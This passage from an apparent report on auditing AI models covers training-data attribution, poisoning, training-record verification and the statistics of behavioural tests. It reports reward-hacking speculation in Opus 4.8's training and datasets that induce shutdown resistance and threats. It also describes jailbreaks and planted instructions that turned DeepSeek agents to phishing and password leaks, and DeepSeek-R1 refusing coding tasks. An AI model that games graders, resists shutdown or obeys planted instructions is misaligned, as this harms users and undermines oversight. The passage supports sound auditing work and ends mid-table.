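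To review Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, had Opus 4.7 summarise them, and asked researchers to read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic considers this worrying, but it found less misconduct in the finished model than in earlier models, including fewer misleading claims about completed work. A warning sign in the training record therefore need not lead to worse behaviour that testers can observe. The concern may still be justified, because none of Anthropic's tests specifically measured whether the model behaves well merely to satisfy its training.

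### Can experts predict these effects?

Ye and colleagues tested how well people predict such effects from the data. They drew 64 datasets from a collection of 6,575 synthetic ones, each with about 150 examples. The collection included only datasets that made one of eight target behaviours more frequent in a small language model trained on them. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and favouring academic careers. For each behaviour, the team picked eight datasets that varied in how natural they looked and in how well automated auditors had predicted their effect.

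Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each read nine datasets and chose a behaviour for each from the list of eight. One dataset was an attention check, in which the behaviour was explicit. Four participants failed it, and the other 21 made 168 predictions about the other eight datasets. They first saw ten of a dataset's 150 examples and could open the rest. In 35% of trials, they opened at least some of the rest.

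In 63% of trials, participants picked a behaviour that the dataset induced. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets. The researchers adopted this scoring method after the study, when they discovered that datasets could induce more than one behaviour. Under the original scoring, which accepted only the target behaviour, people were right 21% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, and random guesses 12.5%.

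GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% partly because, when it missed the target behaviour, it usually chose resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the datasets induced. Always giving that answer without reading the data would have scored 67%, slightly above the experts' 63%. With 168 predictions, the experts' score has a margin of error of at least 7 points, so the study doesn't show whether they did worse than this strategy. The model's 57% on the target behaviour is better evidence that it found something in the data, since always giving the same answer would have scored 12.5%.

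We can't infer from the study how well people would do with ordinary post-training data. Its designers chose datasets that were known to have an effect, and included many whose effects automated auditors had already failed to identify, which made the task harder than usual. But participants had a list of eight possible effects, which an analyst of a real dataset wouldn't have. A real dataset may have none of those effects but have another that nobody has thought of. Real datasets are also much larger and usually mixed with others, which could dilute an effect. Ye and colleagues add that the behaviours were often still infrequent after training, and that some datasets didn't produce their effect again when the team retrained on them.

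### Rare documents

Analysts who read only a sample of a pretraining corpus may never see an influential group of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents can suffice to change a model's behaviour. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 relevant ones, a random sample of a million has an expected count of 0.25. The probability that it contains at least one is

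$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-0.25} \approx 22\%$$

A single odd document may not attract attention. An analyst would need to find at least two to notice a pattern, and the probability of finding that many is only 2.6%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the analyst would need to sample about 12 million documents. Even if the analyst knows exactly what to look for and finds none in a sample of a million documents, the corpus could still plausibly contain about 3,000 of them.

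Scanning the whole corpus with a classifier avoids the sampling problem, but false alarms would far outnumber these 250 documents. Searching for a distinctive phrase is more precise, but analysts often learn which phrase to search for only after they see the model behave strangely, so it makes sense to start from the behaviour.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. The analyst chooses a number $f$ to explain, such as the log-probability of a hostile answer. The method then calculates how $f$ would change if one example $z$ counted slightly more in training.

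Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. If the loss on $z$ counts extra by a small amount $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to weights where the new total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i)\right) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

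$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Weights move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in the behaviour:

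$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A positive result means that giving $z$ more weight would increase $f$. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

A model with a single weight $w$ illustrates the calculation. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number $z$ is $(w-z)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, $w = 3$. Here $H = 1$, and if $f$ is $w$, the influence of the 6 is $-(3-6) = 3$. The predicted effect of deleting it is $3 \times (-1/3) = -1$, which would leave $w$ at 2, but retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The prediction is off because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a third of the data is a large one. If there were a million numbers, the error from deleting one would be negligible.

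In a language model, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix of 16.8 million weights, and the part of $H$ for that matrix has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, treat each layer separately and approximate its part of $H$ with two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. For a layer of this size, each of the two has only 16.8 million entries. They also add a small constant to the curvature, because the inverse would otherwise become very large in flat directions.

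Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus would still take about as much compute as a full pass of training, so Grosse and colleagues first narrowed the candidates, partly by selecting passages that shared distinctive words with the text they wanted to explain. This makes the method practical, but it could exclude a passage that matters but shares few of those words, as insecure code might when the text is an essay about enslaving humans.

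"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimated how much individual training passages affected the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. For the smaller models, the most influential passages often just repeated phrases from the text being examined. For the largest, they were more often related by theme, even when the wording differed. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so it would be wrong to present the top one as the source of an answer. The estimates could also be sensitive to details, falling almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

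It is harder to establish how accurate these estimates are. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which doesn't happen with large language models. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation against a related calculation that keeps the weights close to those of the trained model, and the two agreed well, but they did not retrain the largest models from scratch to test it. Researchers can run that test on small models by training many copies on random subsets of the data, adding up the estimated influences of the examples in each subset, and checking whether the totals rank the copies correctly. For *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained image classifiers on a very large number of subsets and used the results to learn directly how each example affects a prediction. Doing this for a model like Olmo 3 would mean repeating a training run that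 costs millions of dollars.

### Matching the words

A simpler tool, Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), finds long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It prioritizes stretches made of less common words and shows the documents that contain them. Results take seconds because its index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so finding a phrase among six trillion positions takes about 43 steps.

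An exact match proves that the phrase was in the corpus, which can help analysts check where a quotation or an odd claim might have come from. It doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have produced the same sentence after learning from a hundred paraphrases. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. OLMoTrace would also find nothing useful in the owl experiment, since the data contained only numbers. But when analysts suspect something specific, searching the documents can be decisive, as it was in an auditing game (an exercise in which teams look for a planted defect) described later.

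### Screening data with activations

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find troublesome examples before training. They choose a trait, such as flattery, and collect answers from the model that show the trait and answers that don't. They then subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a direction $v$, the persona vector.

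To screen a dataset, they compare each training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would itself give to the same prompt $x$. If $a$ stands for the average activations over an answer, the score for one example is

$$\left(a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A positive score means the training answer lies further in the direction of flattery than the model's own answer. A dataset's average score correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed after fine-tuning. The method also flagged individual examples that don't look suspicious to a reader, such as answers to vague questions, which could increase a model's tendency to make things up.

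The subtraction matters because a conversation about flattery may produce high activations whichever answer the model is trained on. Persona vectors also account for which model will be trained, which people reading the data can't easily do. But someone has to choose the trait in advance, so a team that screened the business-skills training for flattery might have learned nothing about dishonesty. A high score is also only a prediction, and the analyst has to train the model to confirm it.

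### Retraining on altered data

The direct test of whether data caused a behaviour is to train the model twice, once with the data and once without it, keeping everything else the same. Influence functions estimate the result of this experiment, and persona vectors predict part of it. Text matching finds documents that might be worth removing.

Researchers have run the experiment on a modest scale. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who built the Pythia models, repeated the last part of training from a saved checkpoint, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The new models showed less gender stereotyping, and since the text was otherwise the same, the pronouns must have been responsible. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of older language models on left-leaning or right-leaning text, and the models' politics shifted towards those of the text. This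 is stronger causal evidence than the correlation of 0.88, although it concerns extra training on partisan text and not the mixture in a normal corpus.

One retrained model is rarely enough, because results also vary with random choices such as the order of the examples. Suppose the rate of a behaviour varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The margin of error is then about 8 points when comparing two single runs, and still nearly 4 when comparing five runs with five others. The instability that Ye and colleagues observed on retraining suggests that using several runs matters in practice.

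Removing documents one at a time can also give a misleading answer. If 500 pages make the same false claim, deleting any one will change almost nothing, even though the 500 together may be why the model repeats it. Influence scores for single documents have the same weakness. The team has to find the whole group and remove it.

Analysts can reduce costs by repeating only the fine-tuning or by experimenting on a smaller model. Results from Ye and colleagues give some idea of how well findings from a small model carry over to other models. They found the effects in a model with 1.7 billion weights, then fine-tuned five others with 1 to 14 billion. Of the datasets, 72% had a detectable effect on all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect every automated auditor had predicted and 53% for those whose effect none had predicted. Experiments on a small model are therefore least dependable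 for the effects hardest to foresee from the data.

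## How can analysts check that this code and data produced these weights?

A finding about a dataset or a filter in the data-processing code is relevant to a model only if developers used that dataset or filter to train it. Analysts usually receive code, data and weights as separate files, and the weights don't contain a list of the training documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call for auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from, and consider work on such records badly underdeveloped.

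A training record can be wrong in several ways. In an omission, the record lists documents that the model never trained on. In an addition, the model trained on documents missing from the record. In a substitution, the developer replaced some of the listed documents with others, so the total may still be right. An honest error can look like any of these. For example, a developer might publish the data pool instead of the mix, or the settings file from an earlier run. The checks below can reveal a mismatch but not whether it was deliberate, so it makes sense to ask the developer for corrected files and repeat the check before alleging misconduct.

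### Hashes, signed logs and arithmetic

The easiest check is to compare the hashes of the files received with those the developer recorded. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that record the versions or hashes of the datasets, code, software environment, settings, logs and resulting weights. If the hashes match, the analysts have the files the developer signed for, but they still don't know whether anyone ran this code on this data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that sealing a record prevents later edits but doesn't make the record truthful.

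Analysts can then check whether the documentation, code and logs agree with each other. For OPEN-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, they can do part of this with simple arithmetic. The paper *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.8 days of pretraining, a speed of about 169,400 tokens a second and 4.72 million tokens per training step. These figures imply about 407 billion tokens and 86,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the release should contain roughly 860 checkpoints, and a release with only 400 would need an explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a developer who misreports the data can easily keep the totals consistent.

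### Loss on the claimed data

A model tends to have a lower loss on text it trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. Membership inference uses differences like this to test whether a particular text was in the training set. It needs only the final weights, but it works poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights trained on The Pile, and in most settings the methods barely beat guessing. The paper attributes this partly to training on a huge dataset with few passes over it, which left little trace of each text. The other reason it gives is that seen and unseen text are hard to separate, since a new article may share much of its wording with documents in the corpus.

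Stronger methods do somewhat better. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models with up to a billion weights each. Their method did better than guessing, but its AUC (the measure used earlier for backdoor detectors, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing) stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

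If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 puts the centres of the curves 0.74 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts would then catch only about 6% of the texts the model trained on. If a publisher says that a model trained on a certain article and the developer denies it, a negative result would therefore do little to settle the dispute, because the test would probably miss the article either way. A positive result might occur because the model trained on a copy of the article from another website.

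If the scores are independent, averaging over 100 texts makes the curves ten times narrower, and the gap between them grows to 7.4 standard deviations. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. They also warn that earlier successes usually came from badly designed experiments, in which seen and unseen texts differed in some other way. If the unseen texts are all newer, for example, the test may detect their date instead. Pooling magnifies such differences too, so the result is reliable only if the seen and unseen texts are otherwise similar.

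Intermediate checkpoints allow a much better test. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the developer for a training transcript: the data in the order of training, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. For a document $d$ and weights $W$, they calculate how much lower the loss $L$ is on $d$ than on a set $V$ of held-out documents:

$$M(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in V} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

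Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at one checkpoint and 3.18 at the next, while the loss on $d$ falls from 3.25 to 3.10. Then $M$ rises from −0.05 to 0.08. Subtracting the loss on $d$ from the held-out average removes the improvement common to all text, so the rise of 0.13 suggests that the model was trained on $d$ between these two checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, $M$ peaked at the checkpoint right after the document's segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints) and then faded. The fading probably helps explain why membership inference on final weights is so weak. The peak was clearer in larger models, at least up to the billion-weight Pythia model, whose developers published the exact order of its data. Testing 1% of the documents this way and checking the starting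 point and data order together take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

A developer might still try to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from hashes of all the documents. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. Developers have to adopt this rule before training starts, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also notes this limit.

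### Why retraining gives different weights

The most direct check is to run the code on the data and compare the resulting weights with the released ones. But even an honest developer's run is hard to reproduce exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 when it adds 0.004 to 1.00, and still gets 1.00 when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

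Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that different processor models divide the work differently, and that variable memory delays can also change the order of addition. Each tiny difference in the result enters the next training step. Software libraries offer a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine. Donaghy and colleagues add that processors from different manufacturers can draw different random numbers from the same seed.

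Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured the effect on a small image classifier. They divided the distance between the original and the reproduced weights by the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. Even with the same data order and initial weights, the result rose from 0.001 after one training step to 0.955 after the whole run. Deterministic mode reduced the final result only to 0.569.

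A verifier who set a tolerance wide enough to accept an honest repeat of the whole training run would come close to accepting an unrelated model. Honest repeats of a short segment end up much closer together, so the verifier can set a useful tolerance.

### Retraining one segment

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a protocol for establishing who trained a model. The developer hands over weights saved at regular intervals, a list of the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier first tests whether the initial weights look random. For the small image classifier, this test could tell trained weights from random ones after seven steps on average. The verifier then picks the training segments with the largest weight changes, reruns them from the saved checkpoints, and rejects the proof if any resulting weights are too far from the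 recorded ones.

Choi and colleagues use segment retraining too, and measure the error relative to how far the weights moved. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints and $\hat W_i$ is the verifier's result, the segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

If both runs moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. To choose $\epsilon$, the verifier can repeat an honest segment several times and set it just above the largest error. A tighter limit would reject honest developers, while a looser one would let small discrepancies through. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies showing that dishonest developers can exploit this allowance for error to forge proofs-of-learning.

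A replay can also fail because of an honest mistake. Xia and colleagues explain that, besides the weights, a checkpoint must contain the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Without these, replaying an honestly reported segment of training can produce different weights.

Choi and colleagues simulated several false records with their GPT-2 model:

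| What was wrong with the record | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| It joined two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data after the join |
| Some checkpoints came from averaging others, without training | No peak in $M$ for the listed documents |
| The model had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's documents | Too many listed documents without the expected rise in $M$ |
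| One segment had 50% extra text of the same kind, or 5% extra program code | An unusually large weight change, then a mismatch on retraining |

The test based on $M$ missed the additions because a verifier can't measure the loss on undisclosed documents. Retraining catches an addition only if the verifier picks the segment that contains it. Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. This gap is serious because about 250 documents can change a model's behaviour.

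How likely is a random check to find a bad step? If $k$ of $N$ steps are wrong and the verifier replays $s$ of them, the probability of picking at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate that a verifier who checks 10 steps of a 200-step fine-tuning run has a 5% chance of picking a bad step if there is only one, a 23% chance of picking at least one if there are five, and a 41% chance if there are ten. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of five bad steps, the verifier would have to check 74 steps.

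Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual losses or weight changes more often. In runs with a 7-billion-weight model, the steps ranked most unusual included 9 of the 15 with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where the developer had skipped the update. In tests with a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate settings but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. They set the number of checks knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't. The result for skipped updates is also a reason to doubt the rule of retraining only the largest changes. Some checks should be random, and the developer shouldn't know which until the record is sealed.

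Other recent proposals build checks into training. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor verifies each update during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays 1% of the steps. Liu and Sharma report that this detects substituted, added and removed data with near certainty, at the amounts that earlier work found sufficient to poison a model. The statistical test of Choi and colleagues was unreliable for added data. For a model with 2 billion weights, Liu and Sharma's system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

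Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes the data easier to find. If 250 extra documents fall in 250 different steps, a check that replays 1% of steps has a 92% chance of including at least one of them, but if the documents all fall in one step, the chance is 1%. The system also relies on a sealed program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge it. Analysts who receive a finished model can't add either kind of monitoring afterwards.

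### Retraining everything

Even a team that could afford full retraining would get different weights with ordinary software. Analysts could still compare the retrained model's behaviour with the released model's. A large difference would need explaining, but similar behaviour wouldn't rule out a small addition.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for an auditor to reproduce a developer's weights exactly. The developer computes at higher precision than the final weights need, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way borderline values were rounded. The auditor then repeats the training with the same rounding decisions. This worked across three types of graphics processor, for models with up to 117 million weights. If the final weights still differ, the two parties compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the range each time, to find where the runs first diverged. This takes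 about ten comparisons for 860 checkpoints. A third party then has to rerun only that stretch of training.

Donaghy and colleagues avoid the rounding log by making every processor do its arithmetic in the same fixed order. Anyone can replay a single training step of OPEN-1B on ordinary hardware and check that every bit matches, without allowing for rounding differences. Even one undisclosed document in that step should cause a mismatch. At the reported speeds, one of the processors used in training would take about 15 minutes to replay a step, or two and a half years to replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work. Training this way was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. Gensyn also describes its arithmetic library as proprietary, so auditors depend partly on the developer's own software.

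In principle, a cryptographic proof could let auditors avoid retraining the model, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is much faster, taking 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, because it proves only how well the final checkpoint does on text that the auditor chooses. An auditor without access to the weights can use this proof to check a claim about performance, but not to check which data produced the weights.

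## What can be learned by questioning the model?

Analysts have to run a model to see how it answers a particular question, however well they have verified its training record. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and many published tests do only that. Analysts who have the weights can run tests that a chat service doesn't allow, and they know more precisely what they are testing.

### What the weights add

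Analysts who run the model on their own machines can send as many prompts as their processors can handle, without the developer seeing them. A saved file of weights will also give the same probabilities next year, apart from small rounding differences, while a hosted model may change from one week to the next, as Claude did during Anthropic's serving bugs.

When answers are short, log-probabilities save analysts from asking the same question many times. If a model has a 42% chance of answering "yes" to a question, analysts can read this from a single run. Through a chat service, they would need about 1,000 replies to estimate it to within 3 percentage points. This does not work for long answers, because nobody can list every possible essay that contains a certain flaw.

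Analysts can also write the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, the main risk is", and let it continue. This can show that a model has information it normally declines to give. The continuation is weaker evidence of what the model would do without that opening, since a model trained to predict text tends to continue any opening consistently. Analysts can also leave out the chat template, so that the model continues a text such as "The nurse said that". Habits that post-training attached to the role of assistant may then disappear.

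Running a model directly from its released weights avoids any filters in the developer's product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from the company Z.ai, in this way. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially for safeguards.

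Analysts who run the weights themselves also have to get the settings right. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores numbers less precisely, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to rule out configuration errors. The model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

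### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose analysts want to know whether a model that screens job applications treats men and women differently. They prepare 500 requests, each with a job description and a CV, and ask the model whether to invite the applicant to an interview. They send every request twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and keep everything else the same, including the system prompt and the temperature. These are invented results:

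| | Invited with a woman's name | Not invited with a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Invited with a man's name | 200 | 50 |
| Not invited with a man's name | 25 | 225 |

The model invited 50% of the applicants when they had a man's name and 45% when they had a woman's. Only the 75 pairs with different answers provide evidence about gender. In 50 of them the model invited the applicant only under the man's name, and in 25 only under the woman's. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared two separate groups of 500 would get a p-value of 0.11, which most researchers would not count as a finding.

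To plan a test with separate groups, analysts can use the formula

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of replies per group, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that the test will detect a difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 50% and 45%, $n$ is about 1,560.

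In a paired test, the number depends on how often the two answers differ. If $d$ is the share of pairs with different answers and $\delta$ is the gap between the rates, the analysts need about

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. In the example $d$ is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.05, so about 460 pairs are enough. Pairing helps here because most CVs are either strong enough or weak enough to get the same answer under both names. If every answer were close to a coin toss whatever the CV, half the pairs would differ by chance, and the analysts would need 1,560 pairs after all.

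It is hard to change only one attribute. A name can also suggest age, religion or social class, so analysts should use many names for each group and compare names within each group. If the invitation rate is 5 points higher for "James" than for "Robert", a 5-point gap between "James" and "Mary" may have little to do with gender.

Prompts on political subjects are even harder to match closely. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test by the company CTGT that used 152 pairs of similar prompts, with one prompt in each pair related to China and the other not mentioning it. A question about a protest in Beijing and one about a protest in Paris have different correct answers, so the replies should differ somewhat even if the model treats both governments alike. The number of pairs also limits what such a test can detect. If 15% of the pairs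 differed, a test with 152 pairs would reliably detect a gap of about 9 percentage points, but not one of 5.

### What a clean result means

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the probability that it passes 300 independent prompts is $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p = 1\%$ this is just under 5%, so after 300 prompts without a failure, analysts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after $n$ prompts without a failure is $3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring the bound below one in a thousand. Even that failure rate may be too high for a popular product, since a service with ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 failures a day.

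The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the analysts drew their 300 prompts from English questions about medicine, it doesn't cover German questions or English questions about law. The prompts also need to be independent. Suppose the analysts wrote ten questions and worded each 30 ways. If the model's failures depend almost entirely on the question rather than the wording, they have effectively tested ten cases, and the upper bound is 26%.

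*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute. The model failed in all 41 tasks to write an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choice. This doesn't show that it can't write one, because if the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. But it was clearly behind the most capable models, which succeeded in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

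A single success can show that a model is capable of a task. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which proves that it can do so under those conditions. Its success rate remains very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%. The institutes ran this assessment before Moonshot released the weights, and say the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

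### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four US models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When prompted with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

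CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how large the problem is, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for one model, DeepSeek V3.1: 5% for answers in English and 12% for answers in Chinese.

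Language made an even larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025 with more questions. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A team that tested only in English would have found little, so a clean result may not hold beyond the conditions tested.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, with four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering them. For each combination, it picked the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured the success rate on another, because the best of 31 attacks on a given set usually owes part of its score to luck. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model,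 and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US models.

The safeguard results were also mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that did not state one. The US models ran with the filters their developers provide to the public, whereas GLM-5.2 ran without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, so a gap between the results may partly reflect the filters. The comparison is still relevant to someone choosing between a US service and downloaded weights. CAISI notes that users who run a model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse, so for anyone trying to misuse GLM-5.2, the weights are if anything less restrictive than the tests suggest.

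CAISI has a stake in how its comparisons turn out. The 2025 announcement quotes the US Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also assesses "adversary" systems, including for possible backdoors, according to NIST. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the concern about CAISI's stake in relation to a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI concluded from the test that Chinese models were falling further behind, whereas an independent index showed a roughly constant gap.

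For that test, CAISI (2026) fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks put it about level with models released two months earlier. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the overall ranking depends heavily on how many tests of each kind are in the set. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the best US model's 96% on one set of school mathematics problems, but got 44% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, where the best US model got 78%.

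### DeepSeek's code and political triggers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of whether irrelevant political details in a prompt affect the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it benefits when companies worry about insecure code. Its researchers ran the full model from its raw weights, without the filters in DeepSeek's app.

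The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version described a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each combination five times, giving 30,250 replies per model. Another language model then rated the security of the code on a five-point scale. On 85 replies that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

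DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of replies when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

Each version of the system prompt got only 250 replies. If the two figures each come from one version, and the replies are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. If 120 versions are each compared with the basic one, about three would show a significant increase by chance even if the details had no effect, so this one comparison is weak evidence. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong. Pooling all the versions that mention Tibet would give a much stronger test, but CrowdStrike doesn't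 state which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In its written reasoning, the model often planned the code in detail before refusing. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must have come from the weights. They also make the security figures harder to interpret, because if the researchers left refusals out of the calculation, the remaining replies may have involved a different mix of tasks.

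If the drop in security is real, it could have several causes. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected its behaviour more generally. This would resemble the way training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to determine the cause. The table lists its suggestion and some alternatives, with evidence that could help distinguish them.

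| Possible cause | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|
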